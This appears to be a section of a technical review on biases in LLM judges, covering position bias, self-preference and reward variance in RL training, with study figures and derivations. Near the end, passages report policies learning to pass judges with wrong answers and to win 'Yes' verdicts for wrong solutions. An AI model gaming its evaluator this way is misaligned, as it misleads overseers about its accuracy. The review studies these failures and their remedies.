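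When the judge is allowed to answer "equal", a swap test has two more possible outcomes. The judge can say "equal" in both orders, which is consistent, or in only one, which isn't. The flip rate leaves out the second outcome because it counts only the pairs where the judge switches from one winner to the other. When Zarei and colleagues offered the option to GPT-5-mini with the article first, its flip rate fell from 27.1% to 12.8%. But it said "equal" in just one order on another 26.4% of pairs, so its total inconsistency rose to 39.2%. Total inconsistency rose in six of the eight cases.

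Offering a judge an "equal" option can affect its verdicts even if it almost never chooses that option. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "equal" on one pair out of 1,200, yet its flip rate with the article first rose from 53% to 70%. The new wording evidently strengthened its bias towards the first slot.

### Two extreme cases

Zhang, Meng and colleagues ran swap tests on 1,000 pairs of news summaries, with ties allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs. It picked the second slot both times on 794 of these and the first slot both times on one, while the other 113 changes followed neither pattern. A developer who ran it in a single order would therefore mostly be recording which summary came second. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 329 pairs, mostly in favour of the second slot, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 142.

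Xu, Liu and colleagues instead measured accuracy on labelled pairs. On a set of pairs about following instructions, the 7-billion-parameter version of the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* scored 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% with every pair reversed, a difference of 46 points. Its average over the two orders was 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that a judge that flips on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other. Swapping the order therefore makes some wrong verdicts right and some right verdicts wrong. The swing in accuracy is the difference between these two kinds of flip, while the flip rate is their sum, so this judge must have flipped on at least 46% of the pairs. But a heavily biased judge can show no swing at all if the better answer is in the first slot half the time, because the gains and losses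 cancel. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a study of image judges, uses the swing as its main measure of position bias, which works only if the better images are mostly in one slot.

### Why near-equal answers flip most

The model that Zhang, Meng and colleagues fit to their data explains why the size of the quality gap matters. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge picks A over B are

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and 2θ − 2β when A comes second

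where θ measures how much better A is and β the pull towards the first slot. (A negative β is a pull towards the second.) With only one order, a good answer and a favourable slot have the same effect. With both, adding the two log-odds isolates θ and subtracting them isolates β.

With a modest position bias of β = 0.5, answer A beats an equally good answer 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, and the judge's verdict flips with the order on 61% of such pairs. If A is clearly better (θ = 1.5), it wins 98% of the time when first and 88% when second, and the flip rate falls to 13%. The bias is the same in both cases, but it rarely outweighs a large difference in quality. The estimated β for Claude Haiku 4.5 was −2.35, at which it would choose the second of two equally good answers 99% of the time.

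The survey by Pan and colleagues also reports that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small. Results from Zarei and colleagues partly complicate this, because the pairs on which their judges flipped were barely more similar in wording and meaning than the pairs they ranked consistently (average similarity 0.876 against 0.868). But nearly all of the summaries were close paraphrases, which left little room for a difference in similarity, and two similar summaries can still differ in quality if one gets a number wrong. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. That explanation fits the model, but they had no human ratings of quality to test it with.

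A swap test on unequal answers can therefore miss position bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) rules out position bias only for a pair of models of clearly different strength, and acknowledges that some may remain on near-tied pairs. In Subramanian's tests, the best 2026 judges had flip rates of only 1% to 3% on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is wrong. The answers a judge compares in training are often much closer in quality.

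### Generative and scalar judges on JudgeBiasBench

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, compared generative judges with scalar reward models, which can't favour a slot, on a new test set of twelve biases called JudgeBiasBench. Each test starts from a pair that people have labelled and adds something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as attractive formatting in the worse answer. The score is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong, so lower is better. These are some of the results, all for models from 2025 or earlier:

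| Judge | Position | Length | Formatting | Mention of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 45.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.8% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3-8B, scalar | n/a | 12.5% | 22.2% | 18.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, scalar | n/a | 30.8% | 40.4% | 55.0% |

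Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose generative judges are more robust than scalar models, which are especially vulnerable to cues about gender and race. This conclusion holds for the largest generative judges, but size explains much of their advantage. Qwen3-8B, a prompted judge, and the newer Skywork model, a scalar model, share a base. On the nine biases that apply to both, weighted by number of pairs, Qwen3-8B's susceptibility is 20.8% and Skywork's is 11.4%. At this size, a scalar model trained on good preference data avoids position bias and is less susceptible to most of the other biases.

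The position test detects only a bias towards the first slot, because it starts with the better answer there and then moves it to the second. A judge that favours the second slot, like Claude Haiku 4.5, would be wrong on most pairs before the swap and right after it, so it would score close to zero despite its bias.

### Order effects in pointwise rubrics

Pointwise judging removes the competing answer, but the judge may still have to choose from a list. A typical rubric describes what earns each score from 1 to 5, and the judge picks one of the descriptions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of these options matters. They scored each answer ten times, reordering the options so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignores order would pick each position 20% of the time.

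On summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even.

When a judge scores several criteria in one call, their order also affects the scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

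Some of this bias is harmless in training, because GRPO cancels any shift or rescaling that affects every answer to a prompt equally. Suppose that in a share c of cases, a judge picks "5" regardless of the answer's quality because it is the last option. An answer that deserves a score s then gets (1 − c)s + 5c on average, which is only a shift and a rescaling. But within any one group, the bias will affect some answers and not others, which can change their order.

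Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested how the order of options affects rankings of four answers to the same prompt. Averaging over ten orders instead of using one fixed order changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. The range was 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, which showed almost no position bias overall. I doubt position bias explains all of these changes.

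A fixed order gives mostly whole-number scores and therefore many ties. Averaging over several orders breaks them, so a best-of-N system would give the user a different answer on the tied prompts.

### What the bias does to training

Suppose a judge picks the first slot regardless of content in a share b of comparisons, and otherwise picks the better answer with probability q. If the order is random, the better answer gets half of the comparisons decided by slot. It wins with probability b/2 + (1 − b)q and loses with probability b/2 + (1 − b)(1 − q), so its winning margin is

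(1 − b)(2q − 1)

With q = 0.9 and no bias, the margin is 0.80. With b = 0.4, it falls to 0.48. The better answer still wins 74% of the time, down from 90%, so training still pushes the policy in the right direction on average. But it takes about six times as many comparisons to establish which answer is better with the same confidence. A judge that chooses by position on 80% of pairs, roughly the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5, would give a margin of at most 0.2 even if it were otherwise perfect.

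*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) reports a direct test with image generators. In one set of training runs, the judge compared each pair of images in both orders. In another, it compared each pair once, always with the earlier-generated image first. In the one-order runs, the image shown first won 62.5% of 716,800 comparisons. The average reward in those runs fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, but it stayed at 0.50 when the judge saw both orders.

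Training with one order ended 3.84 points behind training with both. When the same rewards were used to pick the best of eight images, without training, the gap was 16.4 points. The difference makes sense because an image's place in the group has nothing to do with its content. In best-of-8, the bias directly picks early images over better ones. In training, it adds undeserved reward to a different kind of image each time, and much of this averages out over many updates. (The researchers say that their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.)

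A fixed order does lasting harm when it is linked to something the policy can change. If a training system lists answers in the order they finish, short answers come first, and a bias towards the first answer rewards brevity. Suppose the judge picks the first answer regardless of quality with probability b = 0.5, and otherwise picks the better answer with probability q = 0.9. When the longer answer is better, the judge still prefers the short one 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the time. More comparisons would only make the policy learn to write short answers faster. Random ordering prevents this, though the bias still adds noise to the comparisons.

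### Remedies and their costs

For a group of eight answers, the main options cost as follows:

| Method | Calls to the judge | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, each in a random order | 28 | Noise from verdicts decided by slot |
| All pairs, each in both orders | 56 | No signal from pairs decided by slot |
| Every answer against one other, in both orders | 14 | The same, and rewards depend on the chosen opponent |
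| Pointwise, one order of options | 8 | Ties and a pull towards certain options |
| Pointwise, averaged over three orders | 24 | A weaker pull |

Random ordering requires no extra judging, so there is little reason not to use it. Judging both orders cancels the bias, because an answer that wins only in the favoured position gets one win and one loss. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* uses both orders when comparing all pairs of answers and when comparing answers with a single chosen one. Xu, Liu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer in both orders, giving a reward of 0, ½ or 1.

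A developer could instead use the second call to judge a new pair. If the judge's other errors are the same in both orders, the two uses are about equally efficient at b = 0.4 and q = 0.9. At b = 0.8 the swap is nearly three times as efficient, while at b = 0 it adds no information. Developers should therefore measure the bias on the policy's own answers before deciding to run the judge in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* explores using the judge's internal activations in one order to predict whether a swap would change the verdict, which takes less compute than running the swap.

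Another option is to discard pairs where the judge's preference changes when the responses are swapped, as Xu, Liu and colleagues do when building DPO data. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the discarded pairs are disproportionately those whose responses are similar in quality, so the policy learns mainly from easy comparisons.

Changing the prompt has not worked well against position bias. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the score options, 99% of the bias remained. Asking for step-by-step reasoning left 92%, and giving two worked examples left 66%. Averaging scores over different orders of the options worked better. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with people, and three orders achieved 70% of that improvement, while five achieved 87%. Repeating one order ten times achieved only 8%.

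Zarei and colleagues got their most consistent results by having the judge write an analysis of each summary separately, then compare the two on each criterion with "equal" allowed. This cut total inconsistency by 44% to 65% relative to comparing on each criterion without the analyses or the "equal" option. The method looks less attractive as a source of reward, because the judges called most pairs equal, which gives GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. They named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29% of pairs, compared with 47% to 76% under the plain forced choice, though the two ranges aren't quite comparable because the first covers separate criteria and the second covers overall quality.

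Training the judge to resist position bias takes more compute at the start but adds none per verdict. J1, for example, rewards the judge for being right in both orders. Ordinary training on correct verdicts may not be enough. In *ConsistRM* (2026), it raised accuracy scored over both orders by only 1.4 points, and training for consistency reduced bias more. Xu, Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers while training their judge. Changing the order then shifted its accuracy by only 1.0 point, compared with 46 points for the *Reward Reasoning Model* judge on the same set.

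Measurements can overstate how much a judge's bias has fallen. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge that initially favoured the second slot moved towards choosing each slot half the time during reinforcement learning. An unbiased judge would do this, but so would a judge biased towards the first slot on half the questions and the second slot on the rest. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on pairs with planted biases, which lowered its overall bias score on JudgeBiasBench from 26.9% to 10.8%. However, the trained judge was more accurate on pairs with a planted bias (77.4%) than on the original pairs (72.1%). It had probably learned in part to treat the planted feature as a sign of the worse answer, which would be a new bias in the opposite direction.

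None of these remedies makes a judge right: one that always picks the longer answer has a flip rate of zero.

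## Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. A judge can show it even when its verdict stays the same whichever answer appears first. Researchers usually start by counting how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. A high count is hard to interpret because it has at least four possible causes, and only one of them depends on who wrote the answer.

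A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Suppose the judge and another model each write a program, and only the judge's program handles an empty input. A human labeller who skims both programs rates them equal. If the judge correctly picks its own program, its verdict looks biased when compared with the human label.

A judge may repeat its own mistake when grading. Suppose the judge and another model are asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. The judge adds 50 and 33 and answers 83, which counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice. The other model correctly answers 67. When the judge grades the two answers, it makes the same mistake and picks 83, as it would have done whichever model had written that answer.

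A judge may also prefer its own outputs because their wording is familiar. For example, if readers find two condolence letters equally kind, the judge may prefer the one that uses phrases it would use. A different model trained on the judge's letters would get the same advantage.

Finally, the judge may recognise its own text, or the prompt may name the author. The clearest test of the label's effect is to have the judge score the same text twice, labelled once as "your own" and once as "another model's". If the two scores differ by more than scores from repeated calls with the same label, the text's quality and wording can't explain the difference.

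JudgeBench rules out favour for an author by taking both answers in a pair from one model. Many other comparisons mix authors.

### The 2024 studies

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own outputs because they recognise them. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised news articles. Each model then judged which of two summaries was better and, in a separate test, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

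All three models favoured their own summaries, and showing this didn't require human ratings. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 apply the same standard, and GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, then GPT-3.5 should prefer its own 40% of the time. For every pair of models, the two rates added up to more than 100%.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their self-preference rose in proportion. When the researchers swapped the source labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own on one set of articles, but not clearly on the other. The fine-tuning also made the models generally more confident in their pairwise choices. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that self-recognition causes self-preference.

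Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that self-preference comes from familiar wording, because judges favour text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, but text by someone else can too, and on this account the judge would favour both.

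### A baseline for hard questions

Both accounts assume that there is a bias to explain. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked how much of it remains once the judge's trouble with hard questions is taken out. They looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's, so that any vote for it was a mistake. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference, and asked the judge again:

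excess = p(vote for its own losing answer) − p(vote for another model's losing answer)

If a judge gives its own losing answers a 60% chance of winning and other models' losing answers a 55% chance, only the 5-point difference is self-preference. The rest of the error is poor judgement of hard questions, so the 60% figure alone would make the judge look more biased than it is.

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judge's difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured. About half of the earlier findings (51%) remained statistically significant. These are some of the individual results, with the middle column calculated from the other two:

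| Judge and task | Own losing answer | Other models' losing answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

The original finding of self-preference on news summaries did not hold up. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had a negative excess on both sets of articles, although this test relied on a newer model, GPT-5, to decide which summary was worse. Some larger models still showed bias. On MMLU, the excess of the Qwen2.5 judges rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

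The average of 90% therefore describes few individual judges well. On a set of maths problems, the average reduction was 99%, but seven of the eleven judges had a negative excess while Qwen2.5-72B had one of 20 points. (That last figure comes from only 20 problems, since a strong model rarely loses.)

A substitute answer can be wrong in a different way from the judge's answer, and then it doesn't test whether the judge is repeating its own mistake. Roytburg and colleagues reran the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones.

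### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant instead. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The measure is

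β = (share of pairs where it picks its own answer both times) − (share of outside pairs where it picks a designated answer both times)

For Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, β was 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero. Models that were good at spotting clearly better answers could still have a large bias in either direction.

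Subtracting the baseline corrects for position flips but not for general preferences for style or length, which Yang, Hu and colleagues describe it as removing. The baseline treats each answer in an outside pair as the designated one in turn, and a consistent verdict is a win for exactly one of the two. The baseline therefore equals half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that favors long answers and writes the longest ones would still get a high β. Claude's negative score might likewise mean only that it writes in a style it doesn't favor as a judge.

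The paired answers are also only approximately equal in quality. The two outside judges differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap that counts as equal. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality, and the method matched them on 79.8% of pairs. That is reasonable for close cases, but real differences in quality could still be mistaken for bias.

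### Labels that name the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, kept the models' own wording out of the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences that they hadn't written. The models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

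Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher than the others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that put more than four fifths of their ratings on two adjacent scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. The effect still varied by roughly half a point from judge to judge, so the near-zero average doesn't show that every judge is free of self-preference.

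The researchers then labeled selections, sometimes falsely, as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The first label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the second. The actual source of the selection changed the score by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and six both raised scores for that label and lowered them for the other.

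Repeating the experiment with research proposals gave a smaller effect, 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for overall quality. The "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

Chae and colleagues take the blind result as evidence against the familiar-wording account. This evidence is weak because every judge read the same pre-written sentences, so no selection could have more familiar wording than another. The experiment does show that naming an author is enough to change scores, which matters whenever a prompt tells the judge that it is grading its own draft.

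### Rubrics and model families

A rubric asks narrower questions, which might leave less room for favour. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check. One set came from coding problems, where each unit test served as a criterion and the judge had to say whether the code would pass. Their measure compares two error rates:

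ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 3% of other models' has a ratio of 2.

| Judge | Accuracy on the coding criteria | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.8 |

A very accurate judge rarely passes other models' failures, so a few errors on its own code can produce a ratio as large as GPT-5's. Pombal and colleagues also compared judges on code of similar difficulty, measured by how often all twelve judges got it wrong. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands. This comparison controls for code that is hard for every judge, but not for mistakes specific to GPT-5. If GPT-5 wrote a faulty line because it misread the problem, it may well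 misread the problem again when it grades the line.

On a set of instruction-following prompts, with criteria such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the ratios were statistically significant. Pairwise judging on the same prompts produced much more self-preference than rubrics did.

Medical conversations have criteria that no program can check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. GPT-5 scored its own responses between 4 and 5 points out of 100 too high by that standard, after accounting for its general leniency, and the small Gemma 4B scored its own nearly 11 points too high.

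A judge may also favour other models from its own family. Pombal and colleagues point out that the larger Gemma judges overrated Gemma 4B on the medical set. But the unrelated Qwen3-30B overrated it by 4.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Gemma 27B, so family preference may not explain the result.

*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, provides better evidence. It used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, it found that judges were still modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable when it came from a model in their own family.

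Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models score their own and each other's image captions. All twelve rated their own captions more favourably than the other judges did. The four models built on Qwen language models also favoured each other in nine of the twelve judge-and-captioner pairings among them. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that reuse parts of it or of its training data. These experiments can't show whether the judges recognised related models' captions or favoured them only because shared training made the wording familiar.

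### When the bonus cancels in training

Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking but leave testing this to future work. The following derivation from the advantage formula uses invented numbers and is not an experimental result.

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt, and a judge scores their quality exactly, apart from one bias. In the first case, the judge adds 2 points to every answer because it recognises the policy as itself. In the second, it adds 2 points only to answers in the style it favours.

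| Answer | Quality | Judge's style? | Advantage, no bonus | Advantage, +2 for all | Advantage, +2 for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | No | +1.26 | +1.26 | +0.63 |
| 2 | 6 | Yes | +0.63 | +0.63 | +1.26 |
| 3 | 4 | No | −0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | −1.26 | −1.26 | −0.63 |

The equal bonus cancels out, as any constant added to every reward does in GRPO. The style bonus moves answer 2 above answer 1 and answer 4 above answer 3. Answers in the judge's style are worse on average here (4.5 against 5.5), but the style bonus raises their average advantage from −0.32 to +0.32. Training therefore makes the style more common until every answer has it, and then the style bonus cancels out too.

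If the policy starts as a copy of the judge, most of its answers may already be in the judge's style, so rewarding that style would change the policy little. A policy from another family that only sometimes writes like the judge has more room to shift toward that style. Self-preference measured between models is therefore a poor predictor of how much training with a judge will change a particular policy.

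Repeated mistakes don't cancel. Suppose the policy answers the question about multiples of 2 and 3 eight times, giving the wrong answer, 83, five times and the right answer, 67, three times. A judge that makes the same mistake gives 1 to each 83 and 0 to each 67. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29. Roytburg and colleagues are right to subtract this effect when measuring how much a judge favours an author, but a developer choosing a reward source can't.

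Preference data are different because the two answers often come from different models. Suppose models A and B each write the better answer in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and an unbiased judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, a log-odds of 1.39. Now suppose A is the judge, and self-preference adds 1 to the log-odds that it picks its own answer.

| | Unbiased judge | A as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A wins when its answer is better | 80% | 92% |
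| A wins when its answer is worse | 20% | 40% |
| Share of pairs that A wins | 50% | 66% |
| Share of labels that are correct | 80% | 76% |

An accuracy test would show a loss of only 4 points, but two thirds of the labels now favor A, whose answers are no better than B's. A scalar reward model that can tell the two models' styles apart would fit these labels best by adding 1 to the score of anything that reads like A. If a developer uses that reward model in GRPO, the bonus will reward answers for reading like A, even though the policy wrote every answer in the group.

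Self-preference can also cancel out in a benchmark comparison when the judge's own model writes every system's answers. *User as Code* (2026) compared memory systems for personal assistants, using Gemini 3 Flash both to write the answers and to judge them. On one of the paper's two benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored every system 2 to 6 points lower than Gemini had, but the ranking stayed the same. Any bonus Gemini gave its own wording would have gone to every system, though the lower scores may only mean that Claude was stricter.

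### Training experiments

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trained a Qwen policy to act as a caregiver. The paper raises the concern that a Qwen judge might reward phrases, sentence lengths and hedging that Qwen models favor, instead of better care.

The closest experiment to that worry is in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), which used GRPO to train two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The judge was the policy's starting model, given a preference for an animal by fine-tuning or by a prompt such as "You love elephants". The policy wrote only lists of invented syllables or numbers, and its reward was the log probability the judge assigned to the list. A second run used a judge that preferred another animal, and the researchers compared the preferences of the policies trained with each judge after 80 steps.

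The policy's preference clearly moved towards its judge's animal in 17 of 46 combinations of model, task and animals. Using only the part of the reward that the two judges had in common removed the effect in both cases tested. So information about a judge's preferences can pass through scores alone, even when nothing in the text mentions them. The shifts were small. The relative likelihood of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7% between the two runs, and the animals the policies named in their answers hardly changed.

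When Kim and Choi then changed the judge, they detected no transfer from judges of the other family, or from 8-billion-parameter judges of either family, including the policy's own. Sharing an underlying model with the policy seems to matter more here than sharing a family. They also made judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of the twelve combinations showed a clear shift by the last step, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it.

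These rewards are probabilities rather than written verdicts, so familiar wording can raise them directly. The judge's scores correlated almost perfectly with the policy's own probabilities, so training also pushed the policy towards its most typical outputs. Familiar wording might affect the reward much less if the judge wrote a verdict.

Experiments that swap one ordinary judge for another have found little difference. *DRT* (2026) used a Qwen judge to train a model to reason about images, then had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rescore 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions at three points in training. Their rewards correlated with Qwen's at about 0.94, and the advantages at 0.88 to 0.90. Repeating the training with other judges gave policies of similar accuracy. In *QUBRIC* (2026), three judges applying the same rubrics also trained comparable policies. But the judges in *DRT* had reference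 solutions and those in *QUBRIC* had fixed criteria, so neither experiment left much room for a judge's own preferences to affect its scores.

A judge that is lenient toward its own model family does not necessarily inflate a measured improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved an agent's prompt, without training its weights, using judges from the agent's family. Those judges were more lenient than Claude Opus 4.8, yet they measured a smaller gain on twelve held-out tasks, 0.069 compared with Claude's 0.129.

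### Models that reward themselves

In self-rewarding training, as in DeepSeek-V4, the policy's own verdicts set its reward. The method can fail badly without outside information, as *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found with Qwen3 policies on grade-school maths. The policies answered with their reasoning suppressed, and the judge saw no reference answer. Training raised the share of answers the judge passed from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%.

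Llama and Gemma judges accepted the same errors, so self-preference does not explain why the errors passed. Even a panel that required approval from three model families passed 55% of them. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that look right to language models in general.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a slower failure when a model's answers to questions about its own solutions set the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to get a "Yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

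### Remedies

The label experiment by Chae and colleagues is a good reason to hide authorship from the judge, and doing so has no downside. It should help most when a judge compares several models' answers, or compares its own draft with someone else's revision. It should help less within a GRPO group, where every answer has the same author and a label would shift all the scores by roughly the same amount. A judge can still favour a familiar style, because hiding the name doesn't change the wording.

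Asking a judge to reason step by step does not reliably reduce self-preference. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, it reduced the excess for some judges but seemed to increase it for Qwen models. Yang, Hu and colleagues had more success with a prompt that makes the judge pick a winner on each of five criteria and then takes the majority. This prompt reduced β by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased judges, but more than half of that improvement came from one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat.

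A panel of judges dilutes any one judge's self-preference. If one of five judges adds 2 points to its own answers and the others add nothing, the average bonus is 0.4. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference without removing it. Koyama and colleagues measured self-preference of 0.15 for a combination of five caption judges, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone, with about the same agreement with people. *CoEval* (2026) drops any judge that shares a vendor with the model under test, so a judge's preference for its own family can't affect the score. In training, this means using a judge from outside the policy's family. This doesn't help with errors that judges from every family accept, and a panel multiplies the number of calls.

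Reference answers address repeated mistakes if the question has a right answer and the reference is correct. Their effect is less predictable when the judgment is a matter of taste. When Koyama and colleagues supplied human captions as references, GPT-4o's self-preference fell from 1.08 to 0.55, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64.

A judge without a reference answer can write its own before grading. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a judge told to recompute the solution still passed 72% of wrong answers. Requiring it to commit to its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, cut this to 1.2%. These were grade-school problems, presumably easy for a judge that stopped to solve them. Committing first doesn't help if the judge's own answer is wrong, as it would be if the judge committed to 83 on the question about multiples of 2 and 3.

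## What a reward must do for a policy to learn from it

Suppose two judges each score three answers to a question about a burn from 0 to 1. The first gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the second gives them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have perfect ranking accuracy (the share of labelled comparisons in which a reward source scores the better answer higher). A user choosing the best of the three would get the same answer from either judge, but a policy in training may learn far more slowly from the second.

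### How far apart the rewards are

The simplest training algorithms push each answer's probability up or down in proportion to its reward minus the policy's average reward. The second judge's rewards are a fortieth as far apart as the first's, so its pushes are a fortieth as strong. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on learning speed that depends on reward variance, the variance of the reward over the answers a policy writes to a prompt. The time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum time tenfold. This limit applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the reward itself, however accurate the reward source is.

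To test this, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, as the truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale, so no source could gain variance just by using bigger numbers. These are five of the seven reward sources:

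| Reward source | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, improved much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the trained reward models worked better than training with ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six reward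 models, one of them built to show this effect, so they are weak evidence of how often accuracy is misleading in practice. The less accurate models also lose their advantage with longer training, as the true reward levels off sooner under them and can start to fall.

Since reward variance depends on the policy's answers, a judge can suit one policy but not another. A judge that separates expert answers well might give a score of 1 to every answer from a weak policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised the reward it assigned the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much.

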